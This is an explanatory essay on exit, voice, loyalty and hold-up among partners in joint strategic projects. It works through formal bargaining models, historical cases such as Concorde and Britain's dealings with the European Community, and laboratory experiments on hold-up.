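# Exit, voice and hold-up among partners in joint strategic projects

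## What do exit, voice and hold-up mean in a joint strategic project?

A joint strategic project is a costly technology programme that several states or companies build together for security or economic advantage. Britain and France built the supersonic airliner Concorde together, and groups of governments have shared the work on rockets, missile defences and a space station. Each partner usually pays for part of the project and does part of the work, so one partner's departure can cost the others much more than its share of the budget. Knowing this, a partner that dislikes its terms may threaten to leave.

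Two bodies of theory help explain what happens next. The economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, lets them down. Contract economists have separately studied bargaining after one side has spent money it cannot get back.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's theory grew out of a puzzle about freight in Nigeria, which he discussed in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The Nigerian railway carried groundnuts from the north of the country to ports about 800 miles away. A railway should easily beat lorries at carrying bulky cargo that far, but the service was so poor that many shippers switched to lorries. By the usual economic reasoning, a business that loses customers to a competitor either improves or closes, but the railway did neither.

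Hirschman's explanation was that the lorries reduced the pressure on the railway's managers to improve. Public money covered the railway's losses, so the missing revenue hardly troubled them. The shippers who left first were the ones who cared most about good service, and they would have complained loudest if they had had no other way to move their crop. Once they left, the managers faced fewer complaints. A railway with no competitor might have come under more pressure to reform, because its angriest customers would have had to stay and complain.

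An unhappy shipper therefore had two options, which Hirschman later summarised in *Exit, Voice, and the State*. A discontented member or customer can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice, or take the business elsewhere, which he called exit. He thought economists had paid too little attention to voice.

In a joint strategic project, exit means leaving the project or ending one's contribution to it. A government that keeps its seat on the project's council but refuses to pay for the next phase has in effect exited, because someone else must now find the money. Voice means trying to change the project from inside, by argument, vote, veto or organised pressure. A partner uses voice when it blocks a design in committee until its own firms get more of the work.

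Partners can combine exit and voice. A minister who tells the other members that her government will withdraw unless they cut its contribution is using voice backed by a threat of exit. She may also keep complaining while her government withdraws. The threat to leave matters most in what follows, because a partner that gets its way never has to carry it out.

Hirschman's third term, loyalty, means attachment that makes it harder for a member to leave or easier for it to speak up. A government that values European cooperation for its own sake will put up with a bad workshare for longer than is financially justified, and may spend that time arguing hard for a better one. The most loyal member of a project may well complain the most, because loyalty in this sense has little to do with obedience.

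### What makes an investment specific

Unlike Hirschman's shippers, who could switch to lorries at little cost, a partner that has built a factory for one project would find it costly to leave. The economics of hold-up starts from this difference.

A relationship-specific investment is worth much more inside the partnership than in its next best use. Asset specificity is the size of that difference. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, gives a standard example from the car industry. In 1919 Fisher Body greatly enlarged its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. Car bodies have no spot market, so if General Motors had stopped ordering, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to another carmaker immediately and without cost.

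Investments become specific in different ways. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, lists four kinds (the examples from joint projects are added here):

- Site specificity arises when firms place successive stages of production side by side to save on transport and stocks, and moving them afterwards would be expensive. A partner that builds a fuel plant next to another partner's launch pad is tied to that pad.
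- Physical asset specificity comes from the shape of the equipment. Williamson's example is a set of dies that stamp out one component. Dies are at least mobile, so the buyer can own them and hand them to a new supplier if the old one becomes difficult.
- Human asset specificity is knowledge that people pick up by working on one thing together. Engineers who have spent eight years on the faults of a particular engine know a great deal that no other employer needs.
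- Dedicated assets are ordinary, general-purpose capacity that the owner would never have added without the prospect of large sales to one customer. The plant itself could serve anyone. If the customer goes, the owner simply has far too much of it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) adds capital tied up in a brand name and specificity of timing. He also points out that some specificity exists from the start, while some, such as skill, builds up as the work goes on. Partners in a long project may therefore depend on one another far more in the tenth year than anyone intended in the first.

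Investing in a joint project reduces the number of parties who can bargain over it. Before the work begins, many firms may compete for it. Once the winner has built its plant and trained its people, the losers can no longer compete on equal terms. The buyer cannot easily go back to them, so it and the winner are left to bargain with each other. Williamson calls this change the "fundamental transformation". A government can likewise shop around for partners when it starts work on a new rocket, but it mostly loses that option after several years of shared design.

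### Hold-up

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use a printing press to show how much an investor stands to lose. The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. This just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day for the purchase price, spread over the life of the machine. The press would be worth $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere.

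The quasi-rent is the part of an asset's value that the owner loses if the asset must move to its next best use. For the press it is

$$5{,}500 - 1{,}500 - 1{,}000 = 3{,}000 \text{ dollars a day.}$$

Suppose that a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. The first publisher can say that business is bad and that it will pay only $3,600. The owner will complain but accept, because the purchase price is already spent and $3,600 is more than anyone else would pay. The first publisher can take almost $2,000 of the quasi-rent this way. Without the second publisher, it could take up to the whole $3,000.

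Hold-up means using a partner's sunk, relationship-specific investment to extract better terms from that partner. Klein and colleagues credit the expression to the economist Victor Goldberg, who had used it in writing about government regulation. Later economists built formal models of the idea, in which partners who expect hold-up invest too little.

The publisher can also depend on the press owner. If the publisher prints a newspaper and has no other press available, the owner can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by pretending that the machine has broken down or needs costly repairs. Klein and colleagues note that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. They suggest that timing is one reason, since a newspaper must be printed the same day, while a book can wait a few weeks and be printed on any press in the country.

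A partner's outside option is what it gets if it leaves for good. The press owner could earn $3,500 a day from the second publisher next door, less $1,500 in running costs, so its outside option is $2,000 a day. The joint surplus, which the partners bargain over, is what they gain together by staying, beyond the sum of their outside options. Klein and colleagues give no figure for what the printing is worth to the first publisher, so suppose it is $7,000 a day, and that the publisher would earn nothing without this press. After running costs, the two make $5,500 a day together. Subtracting the owner's outside option of $2,000 and the publisher's of zero leaves a joint surplus of $3,500 a day.

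At the original rent, the owner gets $2,000 of this surplus and the publisher gets $1,500. If the publisher forces the rent down to just above $3,500, it gets nearly all of the surplus. Output and production costs stay the same, and only the division of the gains changes. But the owner now loses almost $2,000 a day on a machine that would not have been worth buying at that rent.

### Why a contract does not settle the matter

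Hold-up is possible even though the publisher signed a contract for $5,500, because most contracts of any complexity are incomplete. They leave some future situations unsettled, or settle them in terms no court can enforce. An agreement that obliges each government to make its "best efforts" on its own stage of a rocket is incomplete in the second way, since no judge could say with confidence whether a stage was late because of poor effort or bad luck.

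Williamson goes further and argues that all complex contracts are incomplete, because the people who write them cannot think of everything. Klein and colleagues put more weight on cost. Listing every contingency is expensive even where it is possible, and so is going to court. They also show that a perfectly clear contract may not help much. If the press owner threatens to remove the press, doing so would be illegal and a court might forbid it, but the newspaper could lose heavily in the meantime, so the publisher has to take the threat seriously.

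According to Williamson, most gaps in contracts do little harm, and the ones that matter come to light when a large and unusual disturbance hits parties who already depend on each other. He assumes only that some people are opportunistic some of the time, and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Opportunism is likely to be a worse problem for states than for firms, because a treaty may name a tribunal but nobody can readily make a government keep paying.

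A residual control right is the right to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. It normally belongs to the asset's owner. Suppose the partners in a rocket project agree on ten engine tests a year at a stand that one of them owns, and the number seems like a technical detail when they sign. If the engine turns out to need twelve, the stand's owner decides whether the extra tests happen and can ask for something in return.

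### How the two theories fit together

Hirschman explains the choice between leaving and speaking. The theory of hold-up explains how strong the threat to leave is after partners have invested money they can't recover. Neither alone is enough to explain a joint strategic project. The Nigerian railway could ignore the loss of customers because public money covered the lost revenue. When a partner leaves a joint project, the remaining partners have to make up the loss themselves, and they may lose more than money. If three countries each build one stage of a rocket and the one building the middle stage withdraws, the other two have factories for the top and bottom stages but nobody to build the middle one.

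They would therefore pay something to prevent the withdrawal. But the country threatening to leave has its own factory, which would also lose most of its value as soon as the country left. Whether the threat works depends largely on which side would lose more. A partner that has sunk little into the project and has a good outside option can threaten to leave with little risk, while one that has sunk a great deal and has nowhere else to go is more likely to be threatened.

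*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, brings the theories close together. It treats voice as a costly capacity to take part in setting an organisation's policy, which earns members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. That surplus closely resembles the joint surplus of the printing press. Asset specificity helps determine its size, and voice is one way for a partner to get a share of it.

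The two traditions differ on how being unable to leave affects a partner's influence. In the economics of hold-up, a partner that cannot afford to leave is in a weak bargaining position. In Hirschman's Nigerian story, customers who cannot leave are the ones with a reason to organise and complain, and their pressure may do more good than the quiet departure of others. A government locked into a project by its past spending fits both descriptions. It has lost its best threat, but it has good reason to learn to use the project's committees well. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the project gives its members votes and vetoes that work, which are absent from the printing-press example.

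The hold-up literature mostly concerns two firms under a commercial contract, whereas joint strategic projects may have half a dozen partners, some of them sovereign states. Klein and colleagues did remark that private investors in politically unstable countries also face hold-up by governments.

### Which projects count, and what an AI coalition would be

The definition of a joint strategic project covers the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), through which a group of mostly European governments tried to build a satellite launcher in the 1960s. It also covers Concorde; MEADS, an air and missile defence system that the United States, Germany and Italy developed together; and company partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and the AI developer OpenAI. It excludes ordinary purchases of finished equipment, where the buyer can go to another seller, and alliances whose members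 promise to behave in certain ways but build nothing together. The seats that NASA bought on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft are included, although they resemble an ordinary purchase, because they carried crews to the International Space Station, a joint project in which both countries already had large sunk investments.

An AI lead means having AI systems that are clearly more capable than any rival's, for as long as that lasts. A coalition holding an AI lead would be a group of states or companies that jointly own or control such systems and have pooled the chips, data centres, electricity, researchers and trained models needed to build and run them. A single leading company that sells to customers abroad is not such a coalition, nor is a group of governments that has only agreed on safety rules. Unlike a launch pad or a factory, a lead loses its value when a rival catches up, and a departing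 member might help a rival do so.

No multinational coalition of this kind exists as of October 2026. Individual companies build the most capable systems, and no group of states jointly owns or controls them.

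## When does a dissatisfied partner threaten to leave instead of arguing from inside?

Hirschman concluded from the Nigerian railway that people complain less when they can easily leave. He also argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. Together, these claims don't settle whether a government with a good alternative to a joint rocket project would leave with little protest or become the most effective complainer on the project's council.

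Gehlbach reconciled the two claims with a simple game-theoretic model. In it, a member that can leave easily is less likely to start bargaining, but gets better terms if it does.

### What it costs to be heard

In the game, leaders set a policy that divides a benefit of size 1 between themselves and the members. Members get $x$ and leaders get $1 - x$. In a joint project, the leaders could be the partners that control the work plan, and the members a smaller partner that dislikes it. If the members leave, they get $q_C$ and the leaders get $q_L$. These outside options add up to less than 1, so the joint surplus from staying together is $1 - q_C - q_L$.

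Members first decide whether to organise, which costs them $w$. Gehlbach mostly has in mind citizens who find it hard to act together, but he notes that $w$ can also be the cost of opening negotiations. A government might have to pay staff to prepare its case, and it will owe favours to the allies who vote with it.

Organised members bargain with the leaders, and the two sides split the joint surplus equally. The members' share is then

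$$x = q_C + \frac{1 - q_C - q_L}{2} = \frac{1 + q_C - q_L}{2}.$$

Unorganised members get a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The leaders offer them exactly $q_C$, which is just enough to keep them. Organising is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than the half of the surplus that it wins:

$$w < \frac{1 - q_C - q_L}{2}.$$

Here is how the choice changes with the members' outside option when $q_L = 0.2$ and $w = 0.2$:

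| Members' outside option $q_C$ | Share if organised | Share minus cost of organising | Share if unorganised | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Organise |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Organise |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Stay unorganised |

The table supports both of Hirschman's claims. Organised members' share rises with their outside option, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But members stop organising when the outside option exceeds 0.4, so easy exit also discourages voice. They stop because a 0.1 increase in the outside option gives unorganised members the full 0.1 but organised members only 0.05. The leaders must match the outside option of unorganised members, whereas organised members have less surplus left to split.

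In Gehlbach's model, members who stay silent may be in a stronger position than those who speak. Members with an outside option of 0.5 say nothing and end up with 0.50, while those with 0.3 go to the trouble of organising and end up with 0.35. Similarly, investors who can move their money abroad have more influence over policy, but they may get it without speaking at all. Gehlbach therefore corrects the common claim among political scientists that such investors have a louder voice in politics.

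The leaders' outside option also matters. Suppose the members' departure would leave the leaders with nothing, so that $q_L$ falls from 0.2 to 0. Members with an outside option of 0.5 can now bargain for 0.75, which leaves them 0.55 after the cost of organising. This is more than they would get by leaving, so they speak up. A partner that the others cannot spare thus has a reason to argue even if it could do well elsewhere. Gehlbach illustrates the opposite case with Russia in the 1990s, where workers often quietly tolerated months of unpaid wages. The arrears were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear if workers left, so the workers could expect little from bargaining.

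Leaders can sometimes change how hard it is for members to organise or leave. They always gain by making it harder to organise. They may not gain by making it harder to leave, because members who cannot leave will accept less but are also more likely to organise. The East German government suppressed dissent at home while encouraging some of its most vocal opponents to emigrate. The lead partners in a joint project might also benefit when their most troublesome partner leaves, if they can manage without its money and its factory.

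### Two kinds of loyalty

Hirschman's treatment of loyalty, mainly as an extra deterrent to leaving, was one of the more controversial parts of his book. Brian Barry, in *Review Article* (1974), a detailed critique of the book's logic, objected that loyalty normally means more than "a mere reluctance to leave", because a loyal member is committed to making the organisation better. He also pointed out that people who are merely reluctant to leave may suffer in silence.

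Gehlbach accepts two meanings of loyalty and models each separately. In Hirschman's sense, loyalty is a tax on exit, which lowers $q_C$, while in Barry's sense it is a subsidy to voice, which lowers $w$. Both can make members speak up, but they affect members' welfare quite differently.

The members in the last row of the table have an outside option of 0.5 and stay unorganised. If loyalty to the project makes leaving feel worse by 0.2, their outside option falls to 0.3. They now organise, but net 0.35 instead of 0.50. Loyalty has given them a voice but made them worse off, because the leaders know they are less willing to leave. If loyalty instead halves the cost of organising, to 0.1, the members bargain for 0.65 and keep 0.55. A smaller reduction, such as from 0.2 to 0.18, would make no difference, because organising would still not be worth it.

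If leaders give the most loyal members the worst terms, that should be a practical sign that loyalty is making it harder for those members to leave.

### When the others give way

In Gehlbach's model, members can gain by organising even if they have nowhere to go. With $q_C = 0$ and the other numbers as before, they bargain for 0.4 and keep 0.2. In the game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017), by contrast, a member that would never leave gets nothing by complaining.

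In their game, a government takes something from a citizen, but the model applies easily to a joint project. Suppose the lead partners take a work package worth 1 from a member. The member can leave, accept the loss, or object at a cost $c$. If it objects, the lead partners either return the package or ignore the objection. If they ignore it, the member must then either leave or stay on the worse terms.

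Leaving is worth $E$ to the member, and staying without the package is worth 0. If the member stays, the lead partners get a benefit $L$ on top of whatever they have taken. If they ignore the objection and the member leaves, they keep the package and get 1. If they return the package and the member stays, they get $L$.

So the lead partners give way only when two conditions hold:

- The member has a credible exit threat, meaning that it would rather leave than accept the loss ($E > 0$).
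- The lead partners depend on the member, meaning that its continued membership is worth more to them than what they took ($L > 1$).

Suppose the member gains 0.4 by leaving and loses 0.2 by objecting, and the lead partners value its membership at 1.5. The member objects, gets its package back and ends up with 0.8. If the lead partners value its membership at only 0.7, they would ignore an objection, so the member leaves without making one. If the member would instead lose 0.3 by leaving, it stays and says nothing, however much the others need it, because they know it won't leave.

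A member may also leave without objecting even when its objection would succeed. If leaving is worth 0.9 and a successful objection would get it 0.8, it leaves. The paper compares this to wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but send their children to a private one instead.

In Clark and colleagues' game, a member's prospects for voice depend on whether it can credibly threaten to leave. They conclude that Hirschman had the logic backwards when he wrote that people decide whether to exit in light of the prospects for voice. Unlike Hirschman and Barry, they use "loyalty" to mean staying and accepting the loss, so a loyal member may feel no attachment to the project.

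In a longer version of the game, the lead partners first decide whether to take the package. If they depend on a member with a credible exit threat, they leave its package alone, and nobody sees the member use its power. This makes it risky to judge how well threats work from public quarrels, which is a problem for any attempt to test the theory on data.

A member with nowhere to go gets something in Gehlbach's game and nothing in this one because the games differ in what happens when talks fail. In Gehlbach's game, the members leave and the leaders are left with $q_L$, so the leaders need an agreement. In this game, the lead partners can ignore the member and carry on with the package they took. Gehlbach's game probably better describes a project that needs every partner's consent to proceed, while this game probably better describes one where the lead partners can outvote the rest.

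### Veto, exit and exclusion

A partner with a veto can stop the others without leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (2009), the political scientist Jonathan Slapin modelled when a state does better by threatening a veto and when it does better by threatening to leave. He later revised the model for his book *Veto Power* (2011). He also included a possibility missing from the other two games, that the remaining states might expel the objector.

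Two states negotiate over how far to change a common policy, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. A reluctant state, the laggard, wants to go only as far as $L$. (This $L$ is unrelated to the one in the previous game.) An ambitious state makes the proposals and wants to go to $I$, more than twice as far. Each state's loss is the distance between the outcome and the point it wants.

Suppose the laggard's preferred point is $L = 0.2$ and the ambitious state's is $I = 0.8$. If the laggard has a veto, the ambitious state proposes 0.4, the most the laggard will accept, because that is as far from the laggard's preferred point as no change would be. The laggard then loses 0.2 and the ambitious state loses 0.4. Without a veto, the ambitious state can propose 0.8 and tell the laggard to accept or leave. A laggard that accepts loses 0.6.

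If the laggard leaves, each state can follow the policy it wants, but the separation also harms each of them. Slapin mentions damage to reputation and trouble with voters at home. For a partner in a joint project, the harm would include losing the quasi-rents on its investments.

The outcome depends on the size of these two costs. If the states care only about the present negotiation, Slapin's payoffs imply the following:

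- If leaving costs the laggard more than 0.6, it accepts 0.8. The right to leave does it no good at all, because the other state can tell it to accept or go, and it can't afford to go.
- If leaving costs the laggard between 0.2 and 0.6, and its departure would cost the ambitious state more than 0.4, the laggard demands a veto and gets it. The outcome is 0.4.
- If leaving costs the laggard between 0.2 and 0.6, but its departure would cost the ambitious state less than 0.4, the ambitious state stands firm and the laggard leaves.
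- If leaving costs the laggard less than 0.2, it leaves even if the other state offers 0.4.

A partner's threat to leave is strongest when that partner would lose little by leaving and the others would lose a lot. Threatening to exclude a partner works best when that partner would lose too much by leaving. A veto becomes most useful once neither exit nor exclusion is realistic, because the others can then no longer deal with an objection by getting rid of the partner that raised it.

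In the model, an ambitious state agrees to give a laggard a permanent veto if it expects to be the reluctant one on some future issue and wants the same protection. Partners at the start of a long project are often in this position, since none of them knows whose budget will be in trouble in ten years.

Slapin illustrates the model with Britain's dealings with the European Community, which gave its members both a way out and a veto, though it was not a joint strategic project. In 1974 Harold Wilson's government demanded new terms of membership and threatened to leave. The threat was plausible. In a survey that spring, 33% of British respondents called membership a good thing and 39% a bad thing, and 68% said they would be relieved or indifferent if Britain left. Britain could also have rejoined the European Free Trade Association, a looser trading group it had recently left. Wilson declared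 that he had won significant concessions.

A few years later Margaret Thatcher wanted a rebate on Britain's budget contribution. She threatened to block legislation, said nothing about leaving, and in 1984 got about two-thirds of the money back. Slapin argues that Britain's trade had since become more closely tied to the continent, so a threat to leave was less believable and a threat to obstruct worked better.

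When Britain held out over the European Monetary System in 1978, France and Germany threatened to go ahead without it. According to *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (2007), an early version of Slapin's article, the same threat later made Thatcher accept majority voting on the internal market.

The British cases fit the model well, but there are only a few of them, and Slapin admits that nobody can measure exit costs precisely. Wilson and Thatcher also led different parties, and Labour's supporters were much more hostile to membership than the Conservatives'. According to the 2007 paper, it was highly unlikely that any current member could credibly threaten to leave. Britain voted to leave nine years later and left in 2020. A state's exit costs may fall again after they have risen, or its voters may decide to accept them.

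### Why partners leave when both sides lose by it

One objection to Gehlbach's model is that nobody in it ever leaves, whereas real governments do leave joint projects. The leaders in the model know exactly what the members could get elsewhere, so they always offer enough to keep them.

Some partners leave because they are better off apart. If costs have tripled or nobody needs the product any more, there may be no joint surplus left. Gehlbach rules out this case by assumption.

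Other departures may happen because the partners can't find a suitable compromise. In the games of Clark and colleagues and of Slapin, members sometimes leave even though everyone has full information, partly because the games allow so few offers. In the earlier example, the lead partners valued a member at 0.7 and let it go. Returning half of the work package would have given the member 0.5 instead of 0.4 and the lead partners 1.2 instead of 1, but the game only lets them return all of it or none. In practice, partners who can't divide a work package can usually offer money or some other piece of work, so the lack of a suitable compromise probably explains only a minority of departures.

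Uncertainty about outside options is a more general explanation. Gehlbach notes that his model leaves out private information, but a small change to his numbers shows why it matters. Suppose the leaders don't know whether an unorganised member's outside option is 0.3 or 0.5, and they would get 0.2 if the member left. If they offer 0.5, the member stays for certain and they keep 0.5. If they offer 0.3, they keep 0.7 when the outside option is 0.3, but the member leaves when it is 0.5.

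Say the leaders think there is a one in four chance that it is good. The lower offer is then worth $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.575$ to them, which is better than 0.5. So they make the lower offer, and a member that really does have the better alternative leaves. Both sides then lose out on a joint surplus of 0.3. Nobody has behaved foolishly, and the leaders would make the same offer again. (They switch to the higher offer once they think that the chance of a good outside option is above 40%.)

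The member can't solve this by telling the leaders what its outside option is. A member with the poor option would also claim to have the good one, since it would then get 0.5 instead of 0.3. The leaders know this, so they have little reason to believe the claim from either kind of member.

Clark and colleagues find much the same when they add uncertainty to their own game. Members with no credible exit threat can object as if they had one, and lead partners who think the threat is probably real will give way. Clark and colleagues advise such members to avoid anything that would reveal their weakness. Members can also be unsure whether the lead partners need them. With the earlier numbers, where leaving is worth 0.4 and objecting lowers a member's payoff by 0.2, a member gets 0.8 if its objection succeeds and 0.2 if it fails and the member then leaves. Objecting is therefore worthwhile only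 if the chance of success is above one in three. A member that thinks its chance is lower leaves without objecting, even if the lead partners would have given way. Other members object, find that the lead partners don't need them, and leave with 0.2 instead of the 0.4 they would have had by leaving at once.

Urpelainen (2012) shows in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* that states also have reasons to mislead each other before a project begins. In his model, two states choose between shallow cooperation, which keeps them fairly free to withdraw later, and deep cooperation, which produces more but requires investments that are hard to reverse. Some states are vulnerable, meaning that deep cooperation would badly damage their outside options, while others are less exposed. Each state knows how vulnerable it is but not how vulnerable the other is, and they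 divide the gains after investing.

Suppose that deep cooperation yields 2 in total, and that if it collapsed a vulnerable state would lose 3 and a less exposed one 0.5. Cooperation is then worth 5.5 more than collapse, and in the later bargaining each state gets half of that on top of its outside option. The less exposed state ends up with $-0.5 + 2.75 = 2.25$, and the vulnerable one with $-3 + 2.75 = -0.25$, so the vulnerable state would rather have no project. If everyone knew this, the other state could pay it 0.25 in advance and still keep 2.

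But the payment gives every state a reason to claim that it is vulnerable. A less exposed state that makes this claim avoids paying a vulnerable partner and collects money from one that isn't. Urpelainen finds that unequal states then cannot base deep cooperation on what they tell each other, however large the joint surplus. They may settle for shallow cooperation instead.

A government's incentive to mislead its partners therefore reverses over the life of a project. Before signing, it wants them to think it will be unable to leave, so that they compensate it for joining. Six years later, when it seeks better terms, it wants them to think it can leave at any time.

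Urpelainen considers two remedies and doubts both. A vulnerable state could prove its vulnerability by doing something that a less exposed state would not find worth copying, but such actions are hard to find because less exposed states are generally better at adapting. The states could also hand decisions to an international organisation, which would make renegotiation harder. That helps less when the states must still carry out the decisions themselves, and powerful members tend to find informal ways to influence the organisation.

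A partner that leaves gives the others better information than one that only threatens to. In 1989 Hungary opened its border, and tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West. Under Gehlbach's formula, easier exit should have made protest at home less likely, but protests grew. He suggests that protest had become less dangerous, or that the departures had begun to hurt the leadership more. The government's failure to stop people leaving may also have shown those who stayed how weak it had become. Gehlbach cites work by Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, who compared East German localities and found that protest increased with emigration when emigration was low and decreased with it when emigration was high. The first withdrawal from a joint project might likewise encourage the remaining members to speak up, although a project with five members will run out of members who might complain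 much sooner than a country will run out of citizens who might.

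## How does specific investment give one partner power over another?

In the games of Gehlbach and of Clark and colleagues, each partner's outside option is fixed, but in a real project it depends largely on how much the partner has already spent on equipment that only the project can use.

### From investment to underinvestment

Suppose country A agrees to build a test facility for a rocket engine that country B is developing. A spends 60 million euros on it. The agreement specifies what the facility must do and what B will pay to use it. Then B's engine turns out larger than planned, and the facility needs a different fuel system. The agreement doesn't cover this, so the two countries have to negotiate again, and either can refuse.

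With B's engine, the facility is worth 100 million. Without it, A could earn only 10 million by hiring the facility out, and B would get nothing. The joint surplus is therefore 90 million. The 60 million plays no part in this sum, because A has spent it whether or not the talks succeed. If the two split the surplus equally, A gets

$$10 + \frac{100 - 10}{2} = 55$$

and B gets 45. A accepts, since 55 is far better than 10, but it has lost 5 million overall.

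If A expects this from the start, it doesn't build the facility, and the two countries miss a gain of 100 − 60 = 40 million. The main cost of hold-up is hard to observe because an outsider would see only a project that never started, without any threat or quarrel.

B's bargaining power hurts B here, because it discourages A from building and leaves B with nothing to share. B can get the project built by paying part of the cost in advance. If B pays 10 million, A spends 50 million and gets 55 million, so A builds, and B ends up with 35 million instead of zero. Any advance between 5 and 45 million would leave both countries better off than having no facility, provided that B pays only as the building goes up. Otherwise A could keep the money and build nothing.

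A could also protect itself by changing the design. If the facility were worth $r$ to other users, A would get $(100 + r)/2$, so it would build without any help once $r$ exceeded 20. Suppose that for the same 60 million A could build a more general facility, worth 90 with B and 40 without. A would get 65 and go ahead. B's engineers might rightly complain that the design doesn't suit their engine very well. The project would gain 30 million instead of 40, because A would have given up some of the joint value to avoid depending on B.

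Partners can usually choose how much to invest as well as whether to invest. Suppose that an investment of $i$ creates a value of $20\sqrt{i}$ inside the project and nothing outside it. The partners together do best by maximising $20\sqrt{i} - i$, which means investing until one more euro adds just one euro of value:

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{i}} = 1, \quad \text{so } i = 100.$$

The project is then worth 200 and the partners gain 100. But if A pays the whole cost and expects to get half the value, it maximises $10\sqrt{i} - i$ and stops investing where $5/\sqrt{i} = 1$, at $i = 25$. The joint gain falls to 75, of which A gets 25 and B gets 50.

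The loss depends on how much of the value A expects to keep:

| A's share of the value | A invests | Value created | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25 | 50 | 43.75 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 75% | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Giving all the bargaining power to whoever invests, as in the bottom row, solves the problem only when just one partner invests. Lafontaine and Slade (2007) make this point in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a review of the evidence on what firms make for themselves. In most joint projects, several partners invest. If B makes a similar investment, the two depend on each other and neither looks weak, but each still keeps only half of what its own spending adds, so both invest 25 when they should invest 100.

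An advance payment of a fixed sum doesn't help either. A would take the money and still invest 25, because the payment doesn't change what A gets from investing another euro. To get A to invest the full 100, B would have to pay half of every euro A spends, so that A maximises $10\sqrt{i} - i/2$. B must then be able to check the spending, which is fairly easy for concrete but much harder for the attention of A's best engineers.

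### Why ownership matters

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and Hart with John Moore (1990), argued that a partner's incentive to invest depends on which assets it owns. The owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, so it can still use the asset if talks break down. This better outside option lets it keep more of the value its investment adds, so it invests more.

Lafontaine and Slade set out a simple version. Each partner chooses an investment $i$, which costs it $i^2/2$. Each unit of investment adds $a$ to the joint value and $b$ to what the investor could get alone. The partners split the surplus equally, so the investor gets half of any increase in the joint value and half of any increase in its own outside option. It therefore chooses

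$$i = \frac{a + b}{2},$$

whereas the efficient investment is $a$. Investments are worth more inside the partnership than outside, so $b$ is smaller than $a$ and both partners invest too little. Ownership of the asset raises $b$.

For example, let $a$ be 18 for partner A and 10 for partner B, so that A's work matters more. Let $b$ be 6 for whichever partner owns the facility and 2 for the other.

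| Who owns the facility | A invests | B invests | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 186 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 178 |
| Efficient investment, for comparison | 18 | 10 | 212 |

A should own the facility because A's investment is the more valuable one to encourage. But B then invests less than it would as owner, and no choice of owner leads both partners to invest at the efficient level.

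Joint ownership can be even worse. If neither partner may use the facility without the other's consent, neither has the owner's outside option, so $b$ is 2 for both. A invests 10, B invests 6, and the joint gain is 172. Requiring mutual consent can leave every partner with a weak reason to invest, even though the rule looks fair and governments may need it before they will sign.

Williamson and the property-rights theorists disagree about what happens when one firm buys another. Williamson expects less haggling once one firm owns both stages of production. In the property-rights theory, a purchase can make matters worse, because whoever runs the supplier's plant no longer owns it and so has less reason to invest in it. Sovereign states can't buy each other, so in a joint project they mostly choose who owns the launch pad, the tooling and the designs.

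### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested hold-up by having students play the parts of A and B. Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), divided business and economics students in Stockholm between two rooms and paired them anonymously. One student, the seller, could invest 60 Swedish kronor (about $8 at the time) to create 100. The other, the buyer, then proposed how to split the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, neither received anything and the seller lost the 60 kronor invested. Each pair played once.

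Among people who care only about money, a seller would accept any positive offer. Buyers would therefore offer almost nothing and no seller would invest. Ellingsen and Johannesson ran the game without messages, with a written message from the seller, and with a written message from the buyer:

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
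| Average offer to the seller (kronor) | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Average profit of sellers who invested (kronor) | −12.9 | −6.4 | 8.8 |

Hold-up did occur. Without messages, about two-thirds of sellers passed up an investment that would have gained the pair 40 kronor, and those who invested lost money on average. But many buyers took the seller's sunk cost into account. Their most common offer without messages was 80 of the 100 kronor, which repaid the seller's 60 and split the remaining 40 equally. In similar games where nobody has invested beforehand, offers above half are extremely rare.

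Promises worked much better than threats. Ten sellers invested after their buyers promised a particular split, and all ten buyers kept their word. Nine sellers threatened to reject anything below a stated figure. Five of their buyers offered less, and four of those five sellers accepted, including one who had set a minimum of 80 and took 30.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by people's dislike of unequal outcomes. A seller who accepts 50 kronor loses 10 while the buyer gains 50, and a seller who rejects the offer loses 60 while the buyer gains nothing. The seller ends up 60 kronor behind the buyer either way, so carrying out the threat costs the seller money without making the outcome fairer. A buyer who dislikes inequality, however, has less to gain by breaking a promise to be fair. They add that in their game the stronger side made the promises and the weaker side made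 the threats, so the result may not hold when the roles are reversed.

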